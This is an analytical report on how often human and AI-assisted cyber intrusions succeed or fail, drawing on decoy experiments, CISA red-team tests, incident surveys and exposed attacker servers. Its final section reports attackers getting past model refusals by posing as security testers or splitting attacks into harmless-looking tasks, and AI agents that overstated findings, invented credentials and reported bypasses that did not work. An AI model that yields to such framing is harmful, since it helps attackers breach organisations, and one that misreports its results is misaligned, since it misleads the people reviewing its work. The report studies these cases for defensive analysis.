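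Each participant had a laptop with more than 600 security tools and a second computer for web searches and reports. The organisers recorded keystrokes, network traffic and screen video, and collected shell histories afterwards (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, *The Tularosa Study*).

Even with these recordings, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues didn't calculate a failure rate for all commands. They had more than 1,600 gigabytes of data, and they say that having experts label it all could have been as big a job as the experiment itself. Instead, they searched for particular traces, including the on-screen messages from EternalBlue, the leaked exploit that WannaCry used to spread. The organisers had deliberately left several machines vulnerable to it. Software read the text in the screen recordings and counted the messages that reported success or failure.

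| Group | Success messages | Failure messages | Share reporting success | Participants with at least one success message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 235 | 1,121 | 17% | 14 of 34 |
| No decoys, warning | 95 | 1,092 | 8% | 7 of 28 |
| Decoys, no warning | 93 | 3,015 | 3% | 10 of 29 |
| Decoys, warning | 107 | 1,098 | 9% | 7 of 29 |

The 17% in the first row is the closest to a baseline, but it is a percentage of messages, not attempts. One launch of an exploit can print several lines, and old lines can reappear when a user scrolls back. The researchers ran the recorded network traffic through an intrusion detector, which flagged an average of about four EternalBlue attacks per participant in the two groups without decoys. Those groups averaged 41 messages per participant. The detector probably missed some attacks, and the researchers removed extreme values before averaging,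 but it is still unlikely that each message represents a separate attempt. If a failed launch prints more lines than a successful one, the true success rate was higher than 17%.

A few participants can also dominate the count. The 3,015 failure messages came from only 16 people, an average of 188 each, and someone who ran the exploit repeatedly could have produced many hundreds. Counting people instead of messages makes the groups look much more similar. In the group with neither decoys nor a warning, 41% of participants saw at least one success message, compared with 34% of those who faced unannounced decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups' message counts.

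The 2022 review reports that EternalBlue failures doubled and successes fell by 65% when decoys were present. The totals in the table give smaller changes, a rise of 86% in failures and a fall of 39% in successes, perhaps because the two calculations treat extreme values differently.

An exploit launched at a decoy always fails, so the 3% mainly reflects how often people attacked machines that nobody could have broken into. Even without decoys, many of the failures may not have been mistakes, because not every machine was vulnerable to EternalBlue.

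Few participants stole valuable files. Screen recordings showed nine of the 35 people in the group without decoys or a warning downloading files such as stored passwords and system settings, compared with two of the 30 in the group with both. These are minimum figures, because the software didn't recognise every method of copying files. The results suggest that most professionals could not complete even a simple theft in a day on an unfamiliar network, although the briefing asked them to explore and didn't name any file to steal.

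### Routine commands in the Moonraker Study

A smaller experiment, *The Moonraker Study* by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, did measure the success of each command. The participants were 59 employees of a technical company, 73% of whom had no experience of imitating attackers. After watching a 90-minute training video, all participants had two and a half hours to steal a list of running programs from a computer on a small network. The organisers gave them the passwords and initial access to the network.

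The task had six steps: list the machines, connect to one, copy a program to it, schedule the program to run, bring back its output and send the result out of the network. For each command that could have completed one of these steps, the researchers judged whether it did. They counted typing errors as failures.

In the group that faced no deception, 67% of these commands worked and 63% of the 30 participants completed the task. The first figure measures per-action reliability, and the second measures campaign reliability on a small scale for the same people. If each of the six steps had a 67% chance of working without retries, only about 9% of participants would have finished. Participants could retry as often as they liked within the time limit, which probably explains most of the difference.

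For the other 29 participants, software intercepted some commands and gave false responses. For example, it could report that a failed connection had succeeded, or delay a scheduled program by five minutes. In this group, 55% of the commands worked. Shade and colleagues call the difference from 67% statistically significant, but the t-value and p-value they report, 1.40 and 0.013, are inconsistent. With this many people, a t-value of 1.40 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.17. If the t-value is right, the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect on finishing the task is better supported. Those who did finish took 106 minutes on average, compared with 76 in the first group.

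Seven people in the deceived group sent a file out of the network without doing everything the task required. Shade and colleagues think these participants may have believed they had succeeded. Nothing on the screen prompted them to try again.

The Moonraker participants had a much higher success rate than the Tularosa professionals, although most were less experienced. The Moonraker participants ran ordinary Windows commands with passwords they already had, while the Tularosa figure measures attempts at an exploit against machines whose weaknesses participants had to discover. Per-action reliability therefore depends heavily on which actions are counted. An operator who mostly lists folders will look far more reliable than one who mostly tries exploits, even if the second is more skilled.

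### GAMBiT

GAMBiT, a project funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, gave participants more time. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, by Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), covers 61 people who passed a hacking skills test and took part between July 2024 and March 2025. Each worked alone for two eight-hour days in a copy of a simulated small-business network with 38 machines.

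Thirteen of the machines formed the attack path, the only fully connected route from the entry point to the most valuable data. The researchers divided the path into 12 ranks and recorded the deepest rank each participant reached. Participants could not see the path or the ranks. In two of the three rounds, which had 41 participants in total, the researchers also planted misleading files, accounts and settings, called "triggers", to provoke particular errors of judgement. The 20 participants in the remaining round were the control group.

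Most participants never passed rank 2, a server near the start of the path, in 16 hours of work. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) examined the intrusion alerts set off by 33 of the participants. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about a network, accounted for 71% of the techniques identified. Only three people showed signs of setting up command and control, three of taking data out and one of securing lasting access. More people may have done these things without setting off an alert, but the pattern is consistent with the participants' low ranks.

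The control group had higher median progress than the groups with triggers, a difference that was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0495). People with higher scores on the skills test also got further, and that result was similarly close to the threshold.

The groups differed most clearly in where they directed their commands. In the control group, an average of 67.8% of each participant's commands went to machines on the attack path, compared with 49.5% in the last round, which had triggers. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the means and the rest of the argument indicate that the control group stayed closer to the path. The percentages also varied almost twice as much among participants who faced triggers, so the triggers may have badly distracted some of them and hardly affected others.

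A command sent off the path was not necessarily a mistake. Participants had to look at other machines to find out which ones led anywhere, and even the control group spent about a third of its commands off the path. Both groups sent more than 34% of their commands to the path, which is the share expected from someone who spread commands evenly over all 38 machines. The measure is also rough, because the researchers assigned each command to whichever machine the participant had last named, even if the participant had moved on to something else.

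The control group and the last trigger group came from the same pool of recruits but took part at different times, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues found that neither the triggers nor skill level predicted which techniques participants used, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 33.

### Retrying, self-blame and misleading labels

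Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that unannounced decoys produced so many failure messages because participants kept repeating exploits that could not work. People who didn't suspect a decoy tended to blame themselves or their tools. A typical reaction in the first pilot session was "I didn't type that right". The researchers call this confirmation bias, meaning that participants interpreted unclear evidence as support for their existing belief that the machines were real.

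In the dissertation *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (2020), Ferguson-Walter searched participants' chat messages and reports for signs of several biases. Signs of confirmation bias were common in the groups with decoys. The group with neither decoys nor a warning showed the fewest biases overall, and the group with both showed the most.

Warning participants about deception did not solve the problem, because they then suspected it where there was none. One participant, whose network had no decoys, complained of spending most of the day on false trails laid by the defenders. In the third pilot session, the organisers told the team about decoys that didn't exist, and the testers confidently identified real machines as fakes. Only one Tularosa participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

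Whether people feel responsible for a failure may also affect whether they report it. In the Tularosa group with both decoys and a warning, 24% of end-of-day reports described more failures than successes, compared with 27% in the group with neither, even though the latter group had made more progress. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warning gave participants an excuse, so they felt less responsible for their failures and mentioned fewer of them. Logs are therefore a better record of failures than operators' own accounts.

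It is harder to say when retrying is a mistake. The ransomware intruders in Huntress's Warlock case got their tunnel working on the fourth installation, and an exploit can fail once for reasons unrelated to the target. Retrying becomes wasteful when the target cannot be broken into, but only the organisers of an experiment know when that is the case.

GAMBiT's software for detecting biases has the same problem. It raises an attacker's score for base-rate neglect, which means giving too much weight to the latest evidence and too little to what is usually true, when the attacker drops a technique after a failure. It raises the score for confirmation bias when the attacker persists with a technique that is working less often than expected. Almost any response to repeated failure can therefore count as evidence of a bias. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz,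 Doty and colleagues, 2025) gives a more convincing example of an attacker who keeps trying invalid login keys and explains away each rejection.

GAMBiT also tested whether attackers trust misleading labels. One trigger was a set of accounts with names ending in "-adm", which suggested administrator rights they did not have. Nine of the 13 participants who came across these accounts interacted with them. Another trigger was a notes file that mentioned both tempting login details and a slower, more dependable way in. Twelve of the 17 participants who encountered the file pursued the login details to some extent.

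These numbers show that participants noticed the bait, but not that it hindered them much. The false administrator accounts had no clear effect on how long participants took to seek higher privileges. Beltz, Chen and their co-authors also concede that real administrator accounts often have such names. Trying those accounts is therefore sensible, and an attacker who ignored every label would also waste time.

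A contest for hackers at two security conferences better isolated the effect of misleading cues. In *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) gave some participants log entries that mostly mentioned a web page with no exploitable flaw. These participants spent an average of 31 seconds on pages without a flaw, compared with 9.5 seconds for the others. Only one of the two challenges produced a significant effect. A delay of about 20 seconds could matter in a timed contest but would make no difference to a campaign that lasts months.

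### How the participants differed from real teams

The participants worked under handicaps that real teams can often avoid. More than 70% of the Tularosa professionals said they normally worked in teams. Only 12% said a typical job took one or two days, and more than half said it took at least a week. The participants couldn't bring their own laptops, though they could ask for publicly available tools in advance.

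Because they worked alone, the Tularosa participants also had no specialists to consult, whereas a GRU officer could take a faulty program to the department that developed the malware. The participants averaged about four years' experience of breaking into networks, but they rated their skill at analysing compiled programs at only 1.8 out of 5. A participant who needed to adapt an exploit might have had no way to do it.

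None of the testers could choose a different target. A GAMBiT participant who was stuck at rank 2 had to keep working on the same network until the 16 hours ran out. A spy with an assigned target is in a similar position but may have a year. By contrast, the Iranian operator in IBM's recordings moved on to the next account when a stolen password didn't work, and a ransomware group can drop a well-defended company and attack another.

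In other ways the participants had an easier task than real attackers. Those in Tularosa and Moonraker started inside the network and did not have to break in. The Tularosa network also had no live defenders, so the account check that exposed the attacker in the first of Huntress's linked cases would have had no consequences for a Tularosa participant. Every participant who faced decoys set off at least one decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Defenders responding to those alerts might have stopped many of these participants at that point.

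The Tularosa data can therefore show how often actions failed, but not how often an error would have ended a campaign. The experiments also leave out most exposure errors. Participants didn't register domains, pay for servers or keep an online identity for years, so they couldn't make the kinds of mistake that exposed Wang Dong.

Ferguson-Walter thinks the short deadline probably made many participants more aggressive or less cautious than usual, and points out that noisy behaviour had no repercussions. Real operators who fear losing months of work might check more before they act. But a real campaign can involve long hours and pressure from superiors, which might lead them to make mistakes that a rested volunteer on a two-day assignment would not.

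The pilot tests avoided some of these problems, since the three testers worked together, used their own laptops and attacked a live network. They still aimed most of their exploits at decoys, so teamwork did not prevent that error, though this was only one team. Before the fourth session, the organisers gave the testers the decoy system's user guide, which helped them avoid detection, but only by using slower and older methods. A state team with months to study a network might learn similar lessons without a guide, but the Tularosa participants did not have time to.

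The experiments probably make human teams look less reliable than they are at difficult steps such as exploits, because real teams have more time and can call on specialists. But they may overstate how reliable teams are over whole campaigns, since no defenders were there to remove the participants from the network. Authorised tests of real organisations remove some of these limits. However, an AI agent that evaluators test alone on an undefended, simulated network works under much the same conditions as the Tularosa participants, so their results are a fairer comparison for it than a ransomware group's record.

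## How often campaigns succeed despite errors

Red teams are testers who imitate attackers against a real organisation with its leaders' permission, usually without telling most of the staff. Unlike a tester working alone on a simulated network, they face defenders who can cut off their access. They know about every attempt they made, so they can report failures the organisation never noticed. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs such tests and has published a few of the results.

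### CISA's red teams

In August 2026 CISA described tests that it ran at the same time, with similar methods, on two organisations that provide critical services. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the team gained domain-level control of both, meaning control of the servers that manage their user accounts.

Organisation A, in the government sector, never noticed the intrusion. The team found a web application that still had its default passwords, used it to send phishing emails from an internal address and got into four workstations. It then reached three sensitive business systems and the organisation's cloud services, and it read the security staff's email to check whether they suspected anything. Security software raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms obscured them. Defenders dismissed one genuine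 alert because they couldn't work out who owned the server. Cybersecurity Dive concludes that Organisation A could have stopped the team.

Organisation B, in the water sector, reacted much faster. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that three employees clicked on a malicious link and that defenders quarantined their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Insiders who knew about the test then gave the team similar access, which it used to take control of the domain and reach a machine on the edge of the industrial network. The team could not set up a command-and-control channel from there, and defenders isolated the machine.

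The team succeeded without help at one of the two organisations. Neither Starks nor The Hacker News mentions any mistakes by the team at Organisation B, and similar methods had worked at Organisation A. The outcomes differed mainly because the defenders handled their alerts differently.

CISA has described its teams' failures in more detail in earlier reports. One of them, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, covers a test of about three months at another critical infrastructure organisation. The team sent deceptive emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious programs, but neither gave the team access, because the organisation had a security control that the team had not discovered. The team then got in through a hidden page it found on a web server, apparently left over from someone else's security test. About two weeks later it had compromised a domain controller.

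CISA had reported the web server's flaw to the organisation, and the defenders began to hunt for intruders. Over several weeks they cut off much of the team's access, leaving it footholds on only four machines. The team also lost a group of administrators' workstations without learning why, and it never found a route to the network that held the industrial equipment. Its first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data failed, probably because a filter blocked it, but the second worked. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would watch the team without blocking it, so the team's later actions are not evidence of success against active defenders.

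The most conspicuous error in these reports had no consequences. In early 2023, CISA began a test of a federal agency without notifying its defenders (CISA, 2024). A bug caused one of the CISA team's programs to send 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. The team kept its access for five months, until CISA told the agency's security centre about the test. Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on their servers, but the security centre didn't know about their work.

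Staying hidden did not guarantee success either. In a test described by CISA (2023), the defenders noticed nothing, even when the attacking team tried to provoke a response, but the team still missed two of its targets. Multifactor authentication kept it out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time to reach another.

### Dwell time and detection

Incident responders have far more cases than CISA, but they only see intrusions that somebody has discovered. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) is based on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and the same for North Korean IT workers, who get hired by foreign companies under false identities.

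Mandiant also recorded who first told the victim about the intrusion.

| Source of the first warning | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
| Someone outside the organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 44% |

In almost half of the investigations, the victim did not discover the intrusion itself. Victims of ransomware often learn of it from the attackers, who have to contact them to demand money. In the 44% of cases where this happened, the group had probably completed its work inside the network, although it had not necessarily been paid.

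According to a summary on longform.social, the median dwell time was nine days when victims found the intruders themselves and 25 days when an outsider alerted them. Even nine days is a long time for a criminal group; the Devman intruders stole their data on the first day. CISA's team took about two weeks to reach a domain controller. Many of the attackers in Mandiant's sample therefore had enough time to correct failed commands and still reach a goal, but dwell time alone cannot show how many did.

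### Ransomware attacks stopped before encryption

Ransomware victims can say more about outcomes because they know whether they lost access to their files. For Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a research company asked 5,000 organisations between January and March 2026 whether ransomware had hit them in the past year. The results come from the 2,158 that said yes, which were in 17 countries and had between 100 and 5,000 employees.

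The attackers encrypted data in 56% of these cases, and in 16% they also stole it. Victims stopped 41% of the attacks before encryption, and another 2% involved a ransom demand without encryption. The encryption rate had fallen from 76% in the 2023 survey to 70% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so the latest figure partly reverses that decline.

Ransomware groups encrypt data to get paid, and 48% of the organisations whose data they encrypted paid to get it back, which is about 27% of all those hit. The groups therefore succeeded in just over half of these attacks if success means encrypting data, but in only about a quarter if it means collecting money for decrypting it. Some payments were only partial successes, since 51% of the payers who disclosed both the demand and the payment paid less than the attackers had demanded.

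Sophos, which sells firewalls, also asked what part the victim's firewall had played. Respondents said it identified 61% of the attacks before the ransomware ran, but half of those attacks still ended in encryption. An alert only helps if someone acts on it in time, which was also the problem at Organisation A. The firewall missed 7% of attacks altogether, and 29% of those failed to encrypt anything. Other defences may have stopped them, or the attackers may have made a mistake in the last step. The survey did not separate the two, so it cannot show how many ransomware attacks fail because of the attackers' own errors.

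The 41% may also include attacks that achieved a good deal. Devman's victim could truthfully have said it stopped the attack before encryption, although the group had stolen its data. The 41% could also be too low. The question about recovery costs referred to each organisation's "most significant" attack, and if respondents had that attack in mind throughout, the survey left out lesser attacks that did no harm.

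### Cases missing from the figures

Campaigns that fail early can drop out of the statistics, which makes campaigns look more reliable than they are. When the two malicious programs failed in CISA's 2024 infrastructure test, the organisation's security software had raised an alert, but nobody read it. If a criminal group had given up at that point, the attack would not have appeared in Mandiant's investigations, and the organisation would have told Sophos that it had not been hit by ransomware.

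Undetected campaigns have the opposite effect if most of them succeed. If a foreign intelligence service, rather than CISA, had broken into the federal agency, the agency would not have reported the intrusion for at least five months. A team that stays hidden has more time to recover from its mistakes, so its chances of success are probably better than average, though some hidden teams search for weeks, find nothing useful and leave.

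Careless teams are also easier to catch, so operators in general look more error-prone than they are. If carelessness leads to failure, campaigns look less reliable than they are, too. The effect is probably strongest for open directories and weaker for ransomware, which victims notice however carefully the group worked.

A less obvious bias affects estimates of how much errors matter. Defenders may discover a campaign because the operator made a mistake or because the victim was watching closely. Discovered campaigns with few mistakes will therefore tend to be those that met good defenders, who also tend to stop them. Organisation B and the managed service provider in Huntress's September 2025 case both fit this pattern. Neither account describes a mistake by the attackers, and the defenders contained both intrusions. A researcher who compared only discovered cases could conclude that errors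 hardly affect success, or even that teams that make more of them do better, when errors considerably reduce a campaign's chance of success.

These biases differ between types of attack. Victims know when a ransomware attack succeeds, but a failed one may leave only an unread alert, so the known cases probably overstate how often ransomware campaigns succeed. Successful spies try to leave no sign, so the known espionage cases may understate success. Early espionage failures are also missing, however, and nobody knows which group of missing cases is larger.

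Missing cases also distort the median dwell time. Dwell time can be measured only once someone finds the intruder, so the median leaves out intrusions that nobody has found yet, which makes it too short. But a company that removes an intruder within minutes, as Organisation B did, has little reason to hire Mandiant, and leaving out such cases makes the median too long.

The longest espionage intrusions last longer than the victim's logs are kept, so even a discovered case can lack records of its beginning. Mandiant adds that the network devices these groups prefer have very little storage, which leaves few traces. The operators may have failed repeatedly in their first weeks with no surviving record. The longest campaigns, which are often the most successful, can therefore look more skilful than they were.

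### An invented example

Suppose investigators know of 100 campaigns, 60 of which reached their goal. All numbers here are invented. The two columns show how many other campaigns might exist that nobody has discovered or reported.

| | Mostly hidden successes | Mostly hidden failures |
|---|---|---|
| Known successes | 60 | 60 |
| Known failures | 40 | 40 |
| Unknown successes | 280 | 10 |
| Unknown failures | 20 | 890 |
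| All campaigns begun | 400 | 1,000 |
| Campaign reliability | 85% | 7% |

Case files alone can't show how often campaigns succeed, because two very different situations would produce the same files. Most teams might be patient spies who usually succeed, with defenders mainly catching the ones who fail. Or most teams might send malicious emails that filters block, with the public hearing about nearly every success but very few of the failures.

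The gap depends on a single ratio:

true odds of success = odds among known cases × (chance that a failure becomes known ÷ chance that a success becomes known)

Among the known cases, the odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5. To estimate the true odds, multiply 1.5 by the share of failures that become known divided by the share of successes that do. In the first column, those shares are 67% and 18%, a ratio of about 3.8, so the true odds are about 5.7 to 1, which is a success rate of about 85%. In the second column, they are 4% and 86%, a ratio of about 0.05, so the true odds are about 0.075 to 1, which is a success rate of about 7%. If failures and successes were equally likely to become known, the 60% success rate among known cases would be correct.

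To find the true success rate, investigators would need to estimate how often failures and successes stay hidden. Collecting more cases of the same kind would only make the rate among known campaigns more precise. Even if 10,000 campaigns were known and 60% of them had succeeded, the true rate could still be 7% or 85%.

### Targets, campaigns and groups

The success rate also depends on what one counts. Success per target is the share of attacked organisations where the team got what it wanted. Campaign reliability is the share of whole campaigns that succeeded, and one campaign can have many targets. Success per group is whether a team achieved its aims over several years, even if some of its campaigns failed.

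Sophos's 56% is a rate per target. It gives the most weight to the groups that attack the most organisations, so it may describe a few busy groups better than the typical one. A group can also do well with a much lower rate. For example, a group that broke into 40 companies a year and collected a ransom from four would fail at 90% of its targets but make money every year.

The difference between succeeding against a target and succeeding in a campaign matters most when targets are interchangeable. Losing access to Organisation B would not have mattered to CISA's 2026 team if it had needed documents that both organisations held, but if the goal had been to disrupt Organisation B's water supply, success at Organisation A would not have helped. The sabotage of Polish energy sites in December 2025 falls between these cases. The attackers did better at the wind and solar farms than at the large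 heat and power plant, so whether the campaign succeeded depends on what they had been told to achieve.

Over several years, a group can survive failures that would look decisive in a single case. The Triton team lost its access to the Saudi refinery, but less than two years later FireEye found the team in another industrial network. LockBit collected ransoms for years before the authorities named its administrator. But researchers usually name a group only after it has done enough to attract their attention. Teams that failed a few times and broke up are therefore missing from the record, so success per group is probably the most inflated of the three measures. Mandiant classed 41% of the groups of related activity it saw in 2025 as financially motivated and 16% as espionage, but these shares do not measure how many groups achieved their aims.

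### What the data can bound

The firmest limit is for ransomware, where probably fewer than 56% of all attempts against organisations like those in Sophos's survey end in encryption. This is an upper limit because companies usually know when someone has encrypted their files but may never notice an attack that failed early. By the same reasoning, fewer than about 27% end in a payment to recover encrypted files. Neither limit covers groups that profit from stolen data alone.

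Ransomware's success rate has no useful lower limit, because nobody knows how many attempts fail unnoticed. If victims missed nine failed attempts for every attack they reported, the encryption rate would be under 6%. Successes are still common in absolute terms, since attackers encrypted data at 1,214 of the 5,000 organisations surveyed, or 24%, in a single year.

Half of the espionage intrusions Mandiant investigated went undetected for at least 122 days, so spies who get in and escape early detection often have time to work. This does not show that most espionage campaigns succeed, because many may never get in. The data put neither an upper nor a lower limit on the reliability of espionage campaigns.

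Red-team tests avoid the problem of unknown attempts, but too few results are public to estimate a success rate precisely. In CISA's 2024 and 2026 reports, the teams gained domain-level control without help at three of the four organisations. Even if those four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 99%. They are not random, because organisations usually volunteer for the tests and CISA chooses which results to publish. However, CISA says this kind of access is not unusual in its tests, which suggests that the three successes were not flukes. Domain-level control was also only a step towards the teams' final targets, some of which they never reached.

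CISA could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many tests it has run and how each one ended, without naming any organisation. The success rate would still be for skilled testers with legal protection and a few months to work, but it would include the failures, which neither Mandiant's investigations nor Sophos's survey can fully capture.

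## Errors by AI agents in intrusions and tests

Human hackers seldom record their failed commands, and victims' logs capture only some of them. An AI agent leaves a fuller record because it exchanges text with a model for each action. The company that runs the model may see that exchange, and the operator's server often keeps a copy. Since late 2025, such records have surfaced from an espionage campaign, several ransomware operations and a government test that went wrong.

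### A state-linked campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected hackers who were using Claude Code, a program in which its Claude model writes and runs code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

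The hackers built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second.

People chose the targets and kept three decisions for themselves: when to move from scouting to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to spread, and which data to take and keep. These decisions took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours working on a database, while a person spent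 five to twenty minutes.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The hackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no count of the errors, so the error rate is unknown.

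A false report of success can do more harm than a failed action. An operator who mistypes a command usually gets an error message and tries again. If an agent reports a password that doesn't work, the person approving the next stage may not find out until somebody tries it. A reviewer with ten minutes can read a summary of four hours' work but can't repeat the work to check it. On a closely monitored network, the failed login can raise an alarm.

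Anthropic found evidence that, despite these errors, the group collected the intelligence it wanted from some victims and then passed its access to other teams. If "a handful" of successful intrusions means four or five, the group got into about 15% of its targets. That figure doesn't measure Claude's reliability, because Anthropic spent ten days closing the group's accounts and may have interrupted attacks that would have worked. Anthropic also saw only what the group did through Claude.

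The group exposed itself by using a commercial model from a company with strong reasons to look for misuse. The group's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and Anthropic could then see the whole operation, including how the attacks worked. Like reusing an old server, using the model may have been a calculated risk, since it saved the group a lot of labour.

### Ransomware affiliates who used agents

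Criminals have exposed similar records by leaving their own servers open. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes intrusions by affiliates of those two ransomware groups. The security firm found seven exposed servers holding conversations with AI models, stolen credentials and 46 builds of encryption programs, according to Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026).

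The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes messages from 133 sessions by affiliates who targeted an estimated 62 organisations. A person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while commercial models carried out the intrusion through OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. When a model refused, the operator described the request as an authorised security test instead of switching to another model. Refusals are failed actions that a human team's command log would not contain, and here the operator could often recover from them.

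The operators' logs show mixed results against companies' endpoint detection. They had also prepared an attack on one brand of remote-access device, but SOCRadar could not confirm that the attack had compromised any. Reused passwords helped the operators most. In one case, a single password opened the victim's VPN, servers, backups and security management system.

A message can contain a plan, a command's output or a person's approval, so the total of 8,257 messages is not a count of actions. The estimate of 62 organisations also doesn't show how many intrusions succeeded. But the transcripts could support a better error rate than any victim's log, because researchers would have both the failures and the successes. They could judge whether each command worked as intended, as Shade and colleagues did in the Moonraker experiment.

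In another criminal case, the security firm ZeroFox examined a hacking framework linked to ransomware and data theft. It found a gap between the successful bypasses that the AI agents reported and the test output. ZeroFox concludes that AI probably shortened development and testing but did not conduct the operation by itself. The finding supports Anthropic's account with a different kind of evidence, because ZeroFox could check the agents' claims against the test output.

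### The Rhysida files

In November 2026 the security firm CloudSEK published its analysis of an open server belonging to an affiliate of Rhysida, another ransomware group. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes attack tools, data stolen from organisations on several continents and notes in fluent Russian. The affiliate used OpenCode to scout, build tools and carry work over between sessions.

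A new agent session normally starts without the previous session's working memory, so the affiliate wrote handover notes, headed "REENTRY PROMPT", to paste into each new session. A note covered what the agent needed to know about the target, the access the affiliate already had and the rules in force. One rule barred the agent from testing stolen credentials without the operator's permission. Each target also had a folder with separate files for the task, the known facts and the progress so far, which the agent had to read before continuing.

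GTG-1002's framework also saved its state in written files so that work could resume days later. Such files make an agent less likely to forget what it has done, but they can also preserve its mistakes. If an agent records an invented password as a known fact, the password becomes a latent error that later sessions may accept as true.

Most of what the Rhysida affiliate tried failed. They scanned hundreds of thousands of British hostnames for a flaw in the collaboration program Confluence but had no confirmed hits. They built an exploit for another common piece of web software but never found a target for it. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* (2026), their attempts to guess passwords on three kinds of Microsoft login system also failed.

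The attacks that succeeded took less ingenuity. Some companies' VPNs accepted passwords from earlier leaks, and a forestry company had left a default administrator password in place. The most damaging attacks used an unpatched flaw in Metabase, a data analysis program, to reach the databases connected to it. The handover files listed login details for more than a hundred databases.

The affiliate may have recovered from one early failure. In October, the affiliate tried an employee's password on a Brazilian court's VPN, but the login also required a second factor. Rhysida named the court as a victim in November, and the court confirmed that files had leaked. CloudSEK has high confidence that this affiliate's activity was the most likely route to the breach.

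Few of these failures are clearly the agent's mistakes. The operator chose the targets, and a scan for a flaw finds nothing if none of them has it. IntelFusions concludes that the agent mainly made it easier to keep trying many routes at once.

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a more extreme example of low-effort attempts. An attacker using two AI coding tools scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. That is fewer than one target in a thousand, but it was still more victims than one person could easily exploit. The attacker then sorted through the access and concentrated on selected victims. Hackers used automated scanners long before AI agents existed, so the low success rate is not evidence that agents are worse than people.

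### What people approved and who exposed the servers

These operations differed widely in how much the agent did alone. The affiliates SOCRadar described reviewed every step, while the Rhysida affiliate approved only sensitive ones. The operators in The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) gave their agent credentials or an existing route into each victim's network before it began hands-on exploitation. That agent's record therefore leaves out initial access, the stage where many of the Rhysida affiliate's attempts failed.

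At the other extreme, CloudSEK's *AI Agent-Driven Offensive Operation* describes a person who instructed a group of agents through Telegram. The agents then ran complete intrusions unattended and sent back stolen credentials and cryptocurrency wallet keys. No reviewer can catch such an agent's mistakes before they take effect. When a person has approved a bad step, the error is partly theirs, so most of these cases measure how well a person and an agent work together.

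The Telegram operator's server exposed an entire home directory, including the agents' transcripts and a shell history, through the same kind of simple Python web server that had exposed APT28's files. SOC Prime, summarising three more cases from the firm Gambit Security, also blames the attackers' own security mistakes for exposing their conversations with AI. The people who ran the open servers thus appear to be responsible for them. However, an agent that moves files between machines could start such a server and leave it running, and the result would look the same from outside.

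Transcripts make this familiar error more damaging because they can include the target list, the reason for each step and the operator's instructions, as well as the commands that a shell history contains. The Rhysida handover notes also affected attribution. Hunt.io had thought that a Chinese-speaking crew was using a Russian author's toolkit, but CloudSEK took the Russian notes as evidence of a Russian-speaking affiliate. Fluent Russian is weaker evidence than it used to be because an AI model can write it for anyone, but the Rhysida programs on the server also supported CloudSEK's view.

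*Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* (Marchive, 2026) reports that a growing number of ransomware brands have affiliates who use AI. Nearly all the detailed cases come from people who left a server open, so they share the bias of the earlier APT28 and MuddyWater finds.

### Outages and a lost key

Agents can also break the systems they enter. In Gambit Security's cases, AI-assisted attackers accidentally caused network outages through automated configuration changes. As at the Saudi refinery, how much an outage harms the campaign depends on whether the victim suspects an attack.

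Securonix's *JADEPUFFER Agentic Ransomware for Automated Database Extortion* describes an attack in which an AI agent made a mistake that could undermine the extortion. The attack came through a flawed server for building AI workflows. It encrypted configuration data, deleted database tables and left a ransom demand in a new table. The code generated an encryption key and printed it once but did not save it. Unless someone copied the key from the output, the attackers could not restore the data even if the victim paid.

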